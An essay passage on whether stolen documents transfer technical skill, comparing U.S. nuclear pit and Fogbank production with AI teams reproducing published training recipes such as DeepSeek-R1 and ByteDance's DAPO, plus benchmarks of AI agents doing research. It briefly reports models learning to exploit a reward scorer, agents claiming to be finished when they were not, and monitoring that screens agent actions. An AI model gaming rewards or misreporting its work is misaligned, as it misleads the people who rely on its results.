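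That success did not lead to steady production. In 2023 GAO described a plan to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. GAO thought this was probably NNSA's largest investment in weapons production so far, but found that NNSA had neither a comprehensive schedule nor a cost estimate that met GAO's standards. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that both were still missing in December 2025.

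The law required Los Alamos to make at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, an NNSA spokesman declined to answer because the information was classified. In April 2026, nearly 37 years after Rocky Flats made its last pit, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*.

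The targets have since grown. A February NNSA memo called for 60 pits a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). GAO expected the Savannah River plant to be finished in September 2035. In October 2026 the Department of Energy approved full construction of the plant's main building (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*), which has a baseline cost of $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*).

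Most of the $23.5 billion is for buildings and equipment, so the total does not measure the cost of forgetting how to make pits. GAO attributed delays at Los Alamos to trouble buying the sealed boxes in which workers handle radioactive material, and to a decision to focus on the first pit for a new warhead. In *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), GAO blames problems across NNSA's major construction projects on poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices.

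Producing pits is still partly a problem of skill. NNSA is building a separate centre at Savannah River, with no nuclear material in it, where pit workers can train, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*. Even with detailed records, workers would need such a centre because they have to practise this kind of job.

### Which knowledge was missing in each case?

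| Case | What the builders had | What they lacked | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 1953 | Los Alamos's records and fissile material | Experience of designing weapons | First two tests failed | It chose untried designs |
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | Published science, computers and written help | Secret documents and conversation with designers | A design the laboratory judged credible | Nobody built it |
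| Fogbank, 2000–08 | Few records, a pilot plant and plenty of money | Most of the experienced staff | One year late and $69 million over budget | The factory opened late |
| Pits, 1996–2003 | Full records, plutonium and some retired workers | A working factory and its staff | About seven years to a pit of the required quality | Much of the time went on equipment and certification |

Only the Nth Country Experiment isolates design knowledge, and its beginners did well without secrets. Livermore comes closest to testing the effect of access to records, but its choice of designs spoils the comparison. Fogbank and the pits are better evidence about production skill. The quality of the records differed greatly between the two, but in both cases the new staff had to discover things that the original makers had not known about their own work.

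Stolen drawings of a simple bomb therefore mainly supply design work that three recent graduates could do for themselves. Making the materials and components is harder, and took NNSA years to relearn even with its money, surviving records and former staff to consult. A foreign programme would have much less help, but it could also accept much lower standards, because a first bomb would not have to match an earlier product. NNSA needed a close match so that it could certify modern warheads without testing them.

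## How well AI teams reproduce published training recipes

AI developers sometimes publish a description of how they trained a model, and other teams try to reproduce the result from it. These teams are in much the same position as a thief who has copied a training recipe but cannot question the people who wrote it. However, a company chooses what to publish, whereas a thief inside its network might also copy the code, settings files and records of failed runs. Attempts to follow published recipes therefore probably overstate how much a well-placed thief would lack. But authors write papers for outsiders, and internal files may make little sense to anyone who has not worked with them.

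### What a recipe contains

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model more useful. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training raises the probability of the kinds of answer that earn a reward.

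A recipe covers both stages and the computers that run them. The table shows roughly what developers of open-weight models leave out of their reports. Companies that keep their weights private usually disclose much less.

| Part of the recipe | What the team has to decide | What reports usually omit |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The size of the network and how its parts connect | The alternatives the team rejected, and why |
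| Data mixture | Which texts and problems to use, and in what proportions | The data itself and the code that filtered it |
| Learning-rate schedule | How far each training step changes the weights, and how this varies over the run | Schedules that did worse |
| Stability fixes | What to do when the model's errors suddenly increase | Most of the failures, and how the team found their causes |
| Reinforcement-learning settings | How to score answers and how much one update may change the model | Exact values |
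| Cluster engineering | How to divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips | Software bugs and hardware faults |

The architecture is the hardest part of the recipe to hide once the weights are public, because nobody can run the model without knowing it. The training data is much easier to withhold, and a team with a perfect description of the method may still get a different model if it trains on different data.

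### DeepSeek-R1 and Open-R1

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 (Meyer, 2025, *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*), but had not explained how it trained o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, slightly better than the December 2024 version of o1.

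The paper set out the order of the training steps clearly. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its own base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It used that model to generate a much larger set of examples, fine-tuned the base model again on those, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also warned readers about methods that had worked poorly for it. It had avoided using a second neural network to score answers for an early version of R1, because a model can learn to exploit such a scorer. A few sentences like these can save another team a lot of work on an unpromising method, as Fuchs's warning about reactor-made plutonium did for the Soviet physicists.

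However, the January paper gave the central formula for the reinforcement learning but not the values of two of its settings. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, complained that DeepSeek also had not released its data processing, data filtering and training code, which he called the "secret sauce".

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, set out to reproduce all of R1 and publish the data and training scripts that DeepSeek had withheld. After a week, its *Open-R1* update reported that the team could match DeepSeek's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The team did this by running DeepSeek's finished models and marking their answers as DeepSeek had, a sensible first check that required no training.

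According to the project's Hugging Face code page, models trained on an Open-R1 dataset later matched the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them on its outputs. This was a more substantial success, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face could repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

### Why DAPO's first run fell short

In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning itself. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model made by Alibaba. DeepSeek had applied its own reinforcement learning to the same model and reported a score of 47 on the 2024 AIME. The team's first run, a plain version of the published method, scored 30.

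The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. In the ByteDance team's version there were 16 answers to a problem, and a correct one earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −1. The program then gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

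If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers. Clipping limits how much any one update can change a token's probability.

Yu and colleagues found four faults in the plain version, mostly by watching a few measurements while training ran.

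The team first noticed that the penalty for very long answers was disrupting the model's training. Answers were cut off at a length limit, and the program marked every cut-off answer as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. As a test, the team excluded cut-off answers from training, which became much steadier, and the score rose to 36. They later replaced the sudden penalty with one that grew gradually as an answer approached the limit.

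Another fault was that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly. Its 16 answers to a problem became almost identical, which left it little to learn from. The team traced this to the clipping limit. At the usual setting of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 is in effect unrestricted, since a fifth more would take it above 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Unusual choices therefore had almost no chance to become common. The tokens that hit the limit were indeed mostly improbable ones, so the team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

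The third fault was that plain GRPO gave each answer equal weight when averaging results, so a single token counted for less in a long answer than in a short one. It therefore penalized gibberish and repetition in long answers too lightly, and answers grew needlessly long. The team gave every token equal weight instead.

Finally, the model learned nothing from many problems. When all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each earns the average reward and the advantage is zero. As the model improved, it got all 16 right on more and more problems, so each batch contained fewer useful ones. The team began to discard problems with zero advantage and draw new ones until the batch was full.

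| Version of the training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit | 36 |
| Raising the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Adding a gradual penalty for length | 41 |
| Giving every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replacing problems with all-correct or all-wrong answers | 50 |
| DeepSeek's result with the same base model | 47 |

The finished method beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so the table does not show how much each would have achieved alone or in another order. The team averaged 32 runs of the test for each version, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation between training runs. A gain of one or two points may therefore mean little, and the team kept the equal weighting of tokens mainly because it made training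 more stable.

### What DeepSeek had left out

Yu and colleagues noted that other groups had run into similar trouble, and suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. DeepSeek's later disclosures support this suspicion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers' comments during R1's peer review at *Nature*.

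The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the missing settings. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit at 10, fifty times the usual value, and it calls this setting crucial. With a limit of 10, a token's probability can rise elevenfold in one update, for example from 0.01 to 0.11. The list of contributors credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large limit.

DeepSeek and the ByteDance team had apparently met the same problem and loosened the same limit, though by very different amounts. This is AI's closest parallel to the wire in Collins's laser. The published formula included the limit but not its value, and anyone who used the customary value would get a worse model. The right value was relational knowledge, which DeepSeek could have stated in one line. A thief with DeepSeek's settings files would presumably have found it immediately.

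The revised paper describes a similar problem with PPO, an older method from which GRPO derives. Most publicly available versions of PPO set one parameter to 0.95 by default. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at that value but nearly as well when DeepSeek changed it to 1.0. Someone who tried PPO with the default might reasonably have blamed the method itself.

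The ByteDance team worked these things out from documents, which the laser builders could not do. In their paper, they mention no help from DeepSeek and thank only ByteDance colleagues. The paper came out about two months after R1, though a team like this had probably already been working on reinforcement learning.

The ByteDance team's version also fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that copies come out different. The team matched DeepSeek's result with a different clipping limit and its own set of 17,000 problems, which it rewrote so that every answer was a whole number. It also dropped the formula's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which DeepSeek had kept. Because the data and several settings differed, nobody can say how much of the original 17-point gap came from details missing from DeepSeek's paper.

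The test was also fairly narrow. The team trained only for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and started from a base model that Alibaba had already trained and published. Pretraining such a model takes skill as well, but the team could use the result without needing that skill, which is another case of black-boxing.

Unlike DeepSeek, the ByteDance team released its training code and data, and its fixes soon appeared in other researchers' papers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains them in under a page. It describes the change to the averaging as a "single global token-level normalizer", whereas *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the averaging as separate for each prompt. The two may mean the same thing, but a programmer who couldn't check the code might write a different program from each description.

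### What training papers leave out

The four fixes are easy to describe, but finding them took judgement about which measurements to watch and what a healthy run looks like. Yu and colleagues described some of this judgement. They found that a slow rise in entropy was a good sign, and that a model's rewards on its training problems often correlated little with its score on new ones. They also admitted that small changes in data or settings could grow into large differences, and that changes they had good reason to expect to help often did not.

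DeepSeek's list of contributors names three people who oversaw and monitored the final phase of R1's training. DeepSeek evidently wanted experienced people to watch the run even though it had already written the recipe.

Hugging Face wrote *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) to record this side of the work. It says that published reports "only show what worked" and make every decision look obvious in hindsight. They omit late-night repairs to the software that feeds data to the chips, sudden jumps in the model's error, and faults in tensor parallelism, which splits one layer of a network across several chips.

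Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who also reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, writes in the summary of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that a fault can spoil a training run for days without being noticed. He adds that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Such a fault is harder to notice than a crash because the program keeps running. Staff can suspect it only if they already have some idea of how good the model should be at that point.

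Both statements come from people at one company who were introducing their own guide or lecture, so they had some reason to emphasise how much other reports leave out. But the missing clipping limit shows the complaint is justified in at least one important case.

Meta set an early example of openness in 2022 by publishing the training logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its engineers recorded hardware failures and times when training became unstable. When it did, they usually went back to a saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo project and Stanford's Marin project have released data, code and training records along with their models.

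Hugging Face has done something similar for cluster engineering. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* describes a free manual of nearly 100 pages on how to spread training over many chips. The manual took over six months to produce and draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips (GPUs). A new team can now read the results in a few days instead of measuring them itself. But the largest developers use much bigger clusters, and these experiments would not have revealed faults that appear only at that scale.

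The playbooks make the strong thesis less plausible for AI, since much of what looked like craft can be written in a manual. They may also have made published recipes a better proxy for stolen ones, because they disclose the kind of internal records of failures that a thief would otherwise get and a reader would not.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The leading AI companies have not stayed very far ahead of rivals who lack their recipes. DeepSeek's R1 matched the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 the following month, only four months after o1 first appeared. If unwritten skill were a serious barrier in AI, one would expect a longer lead.

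Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It combines scores on many tests into one index and calculates, for each day, how long ago the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. Between January and late May 2026, the lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at three months.

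The figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's main method counts an open model as caught up when the closed one is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer, because companies with closed models do not always release their best ones and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them harder for the public tests.

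Other measurements mostly fall between three and seven months:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, was still well ahead, with a score of 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.
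- Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the lag on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since R1. It warns that such comparisons run every model in the same simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

Models with equal test scores may also differ in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that open models from the summer of 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that companies pay for. If they are right, the practical gap between open and closed models in early 2025 was larger than R1's scores suggested.

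These figures suggest a limit on the benefit of stealing a recipe, though they do not measure how long it takes to reproduce one, since the open developers may have used different recipes. If an open developer reaches a closed model's level in four to seven months without the recipe, stealing it could have brought that date forward by at most that long. The Nth Country Experiment supported a similar argument about stolen bomb designs. The limit applies only to developers about as capable as DeepSeek or Alibaba. A weaker developer might gain much more time, or be unable to use the recipe at all. Theft could also help a strong rival move ahead, which a measure of catching up would not show.

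### Why do they catch up?

Rivals might catch up because the methods are easy to rediscover, somebody publishes them, staff change employers, developers train on a competitor's outputs, or everyone knows that the result is possible. The average lag is compatible with any mixture of these explanations, so individual cases are more informative.

Knowing that it could be done probably mattered a great deal for R1 itself. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, and says that other approaches had failed to match it. OpenAI had in effect announced that the problem had a solution, as the United States did at Hiroshima. But DeepSeek already had one of the main tools, GRPO, which its researchers had published in early 2024, months before o1 appeared.

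OpenAI staff suspected that DeepSeek had also trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that it had not trained R1 to copy OpenAI's reasoning examples, although it had trained the base model on web pages that included some text written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American quotes Tunstall as saying that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without such copying.

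ByteDance's team used reinforcement learning to raise the AIME score of a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from near zero to 50. The team trained it on problems with known answers and used no examples of reasoning from another model. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce much of a model's reasoning ability by itself, but the evidence is imperfect because outsiders do not know everything that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5.

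Distillation is nevertheless a very effective shortcut. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning written by R1, the model scored 72.6 on the AIME, against 47 for reinforcement learning on the same base model. Someone with access to a strong model's outputs can skip most of the recipe and get a better small model than by following it. But somebody else has to make the strong model first, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop rivals from distilling theirs.

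Publication is probably the main reason reasoning methods spread so fast after January 2025. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1. The ByteDance team started from a published method and an open-weight base model, then published its own improvements. In nuclear weapons, only spies and a few official disclosures spread methods in a comparable way. The contribution of employees who changed companies is harder to judge from test scores, which don't record such moves.

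Differences in access to computing power make it harder to judge a developer's know-how from its progress, just as differences in access to fissile material do for bomb programmes. A developer may be four months behind because it lacks chips, even if its staff know exactly what to do. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error. If the estimate is roughly right, Kimi's developers were not short of skill, and a shortage of chips may explain some of their remaining lag behind newer closed models.

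### Failed runs can be repeated

A weapons designer could learn only a limited amount from each nuclear test. An AI team can record every step of a failed run, save copies of the model as it trains, and restart from the last good copy with a single setting changed. This let the ByteDance team attribute its gains to particular changes, which was harder for Livermore to do after its failures in 1953.

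AI teams can also pass on small practical details in a form that others can use immediately. The installation instructions for Open-R1 include a warning that its software depends on one version of CUDA, the system that lets programs use Nvidia's chips, and that users who see a certain kind of crash should check which version they have. It could easily take a new team several days to work this out. Somebody who had run into the problem described it in two sentences, which every later user received with the code.

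A thief may be able to steal much more of an AI developer's skill than of a weapons laboratory's, because so much of the developer's work leaves records on a computer. A thief who copies the logs may learn which settings failed, but not always what the staff concluded from the failures.

Repeating training runs is expensive, however. Scientific American reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model, so a company could repeat the reasoning stage about twenty times for the cost of pretraining once. Rival models were thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars even then, and few organisations can afford several runs on that scale to find out what went wrong.

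Developers save money by testing ideas on small models first. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* lists a chapter called "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what difference it makes. Bomb programmes economised similarly by practising without fissile material. But some training problems appear only at full size, when the team may be unable to pay for a second attempt. Someone has to decide whether a strange-looking curve is harmless or a reason to stop a run that has already used up most of the budget. Only a few organisations have made that decision at the largest scale, so newcomers have few people to learn from.

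## Experiments on whether AI systems can supply the missing skill

A newcomer with nobody to learn from might ask an AI model instead. If the model can fill gaps in written instructions, stolen documents become more useful. Developers train models on far more text than any engineer could read, so a model may well be able to supply the usual value of a setting or cause of a crash. It is much less likely to supply something that nobody wrote down, such as the impurity that made Fogbank work.

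Most of the tests so far concern AI research and use agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps on its own.

### Rebuilding results from a published paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent got a paper, a computer with one AI chip, internet access and 12 hours. It had to write all the code itself and could not look at the original code. The researchers then ran the finished code on a fresh machine, and another model marked it against a checklist that one of the paper's authors had helped to write. The 20 checklists had 8,316 items in all.

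The best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0 per cent on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.0 per cent, and the other three models each scored less than 5 per cent.

For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for o1. The agent led at first but improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The people could also use AI assistants, so their scores may partly reflect AI help.

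Some of the agents' difficulties had little to do with missing knowledge. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and rewrote the instructions, o1's average score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, while Claude's fell.

The original authors supplied a page of clarifications for each paper, because the papers left some things unclear, and both agents and people received these pages. A thief cannot ask for such clarifications, so the scores probably overstate what anyone could do with the paper alone. However, Starace and colleagues did not expect even the authors' own code to score 100 per cent, since such code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

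### How much a better description helps

Another benchmark comes closer to measuring how much a written description helps. Since June 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. By May 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record came with its training script and a public summary of the changes.

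Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into tasks. An agent received the script behind one record and tried to match the next. In some runs it had no help. In others it received hints, which could be pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language), a description in prose or a short imitation of a research paper. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

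score = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half the improvement. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was generally the best of the four models when it had hints. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

| Help the agent received | Share of the improvement recovered |
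|---|---|
| None | Under 20 per cent |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 per cent |
| Prose description | 16–26 per cent |
| Short paper | 12–25 per cent |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38 per cent |
| All three | 24–46 per cent |

Pseudocode helped by far the most of the hints, and an imitation paper by itself helped o3-mini very little. Adding prose to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score under every search method. DeepSeek's R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. It did much better with all three hints together. One record relied on a software tool that may have been too new for the models to know, but scores on that record fell slightly when the researchers supplied the tool's documentation.

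In all these runs the agent started from a correct script. Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini try to reproduce each record starting from its own version of the previous one. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. This test is more like following a stolen recipe, because a mistake at one stage carries over to the next.

Although the hints described the actual changes, the agents recovered less than half of the benefit on average. They mostly lacked the ability to turn a description into working code. That is an obstacle for someone who has stolen only reports, but a much smaller one for someone who has stolen the scripts.

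### What newer agents can and cannot do

The models in these two benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun a paper's code on its data and get the published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than *PaperBench* because the code already exists, but a thief who has copied a developer's files may well have the code too.

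Agents have also become better at finding improvements without hints. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train the same small model and reportedly beat the human baseline. Although that test differed from the 2025 benchmark, its result makes the old scores a poor guide to current agents.

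In both cases a program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research questions where a program cannot. They found two teams whose papers were not yet public and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and access to the web. Each team, which had spent months on its question, then marked the agent's paper as it would a conference submission.

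The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' initial ideas were good and closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished early with more than half of the model budget unspent. They sent drafts dozens of times to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had the criticism in writing but did not know how to act on it, which is close to what weapons designers meant by a lack of judgement.

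Two papers are a very small sample, and the markers knew they were reading an agent's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the researchers thought the poor quality was unmistakable, and a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

There is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. According to a summary on gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is a second-hand account of a company's claim about its own models. Choosing one good step is also easier than recognising, two days into a project, that the whole plan has failed.

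The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues understates how useful an agent would be to someone copying a stolen recipe, because the thief does not have to choose a research question. The agent would mainly do engineering, which agents now do well. Judgement would matter when the copy did not work and nobody knew why, or when the thief wanted to go beyond the original.

### A laboratory trial with novices

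AI agents can run code, but they cannot hold a pipette or machine a metal part. The best evidence on whether AI can help people with physical skills comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without a teacher or written procedures. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

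The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If three more people in the group with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

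Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the easier tasks, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But that range includes no effect, and they devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

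Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. This makes sense if much of what they needed was skill that people learn by watching others. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

The strong thesis holds that documents are useless without people who have done the work. The trial shows that this is false for this kind of work, at least if videos count as documents, because five novices completed the sequence using only the internet. Most participants failed, however, even with eight weeks and a well-equipped laboratory. A government programme would employ trained staff, who might get more out of a model than a novice because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, or might get less because they already know most of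 what they could learn from it.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The newer models may be much better at guiding a beginner, but success on written tests is weak evidence of that, because the models in the 2025 trial had already outscored experts on several written biology tests.

### Does working through agents turn know-how into files?

If an agent repairs a failing training run that an engineer would once have fixed from experience, the engineer has to tell it in writing what to try and correct it when it goes wrong. The instructions, the attempts and the final code are all stored on a computer. Some of what Collins called relational knowledge, such as details an expert would not think to mention, may get written down because the agent fails without it. More of a laboratory's skill would then be in files that a thief could copy.

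This matters only if agents do a large share of the work, and at Anthropic they do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI has automated the company's research and development. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

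Anthropic produced these figures about itself and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. It based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, so they may miss work people did in conversation or in their heads, which is where one would expect to find tacit knowledge.

The volume of records is large. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that software screened every action before an agent carried it out, totalling more than a billion decisions that month. According to Mint, another system checks agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review.

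But transcripts, like training logs, often leave out people's reasoning. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic study, which found that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Some of the replies will explain the problem in full, but others will be a single word of approval, from which a later reader can learn almost nothing about how the person reached that judgment. A thief would also have to find the useful passages among millions of routine ones, though another model could help.

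None of these experiments included a direct test, which would be to give one team's transcripts to another team and measure how much faster the second team worked. The speedrunning results suggest that giving a model more text does not automatically make it more skilled, but the models tested are now well out of date.

Anthropic evidently thinks that written information about its methods would help competitors. In autumn 2026 it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*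 (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, and a company preparing to sell shares has ordinary reasons for secrecy. But if all the important knowledge were in people's heads, there would be little reason to remove the details from a report.

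### Skill in the weights

Stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research would give the thief some of that research skill directly. The thief could use the model to work on its successor without knowing how the developer had trained it, whereas a bomb cannot help anyone design another bomb.

How much skill this would transfer depends on how much the model contributes now. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged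 it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Most of the speed-up, however, came from people using the models as research assistants. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. That agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found using weaker, publicly available models. Someone who stole the weights would get a model that is excellent at engineering, but not the researchers who decide what it should work on. A capable rival could use the model almost at once because it has its own researchers. A group without any would probably waste much of its effort on poor research directions, as the agents in the experiment did.

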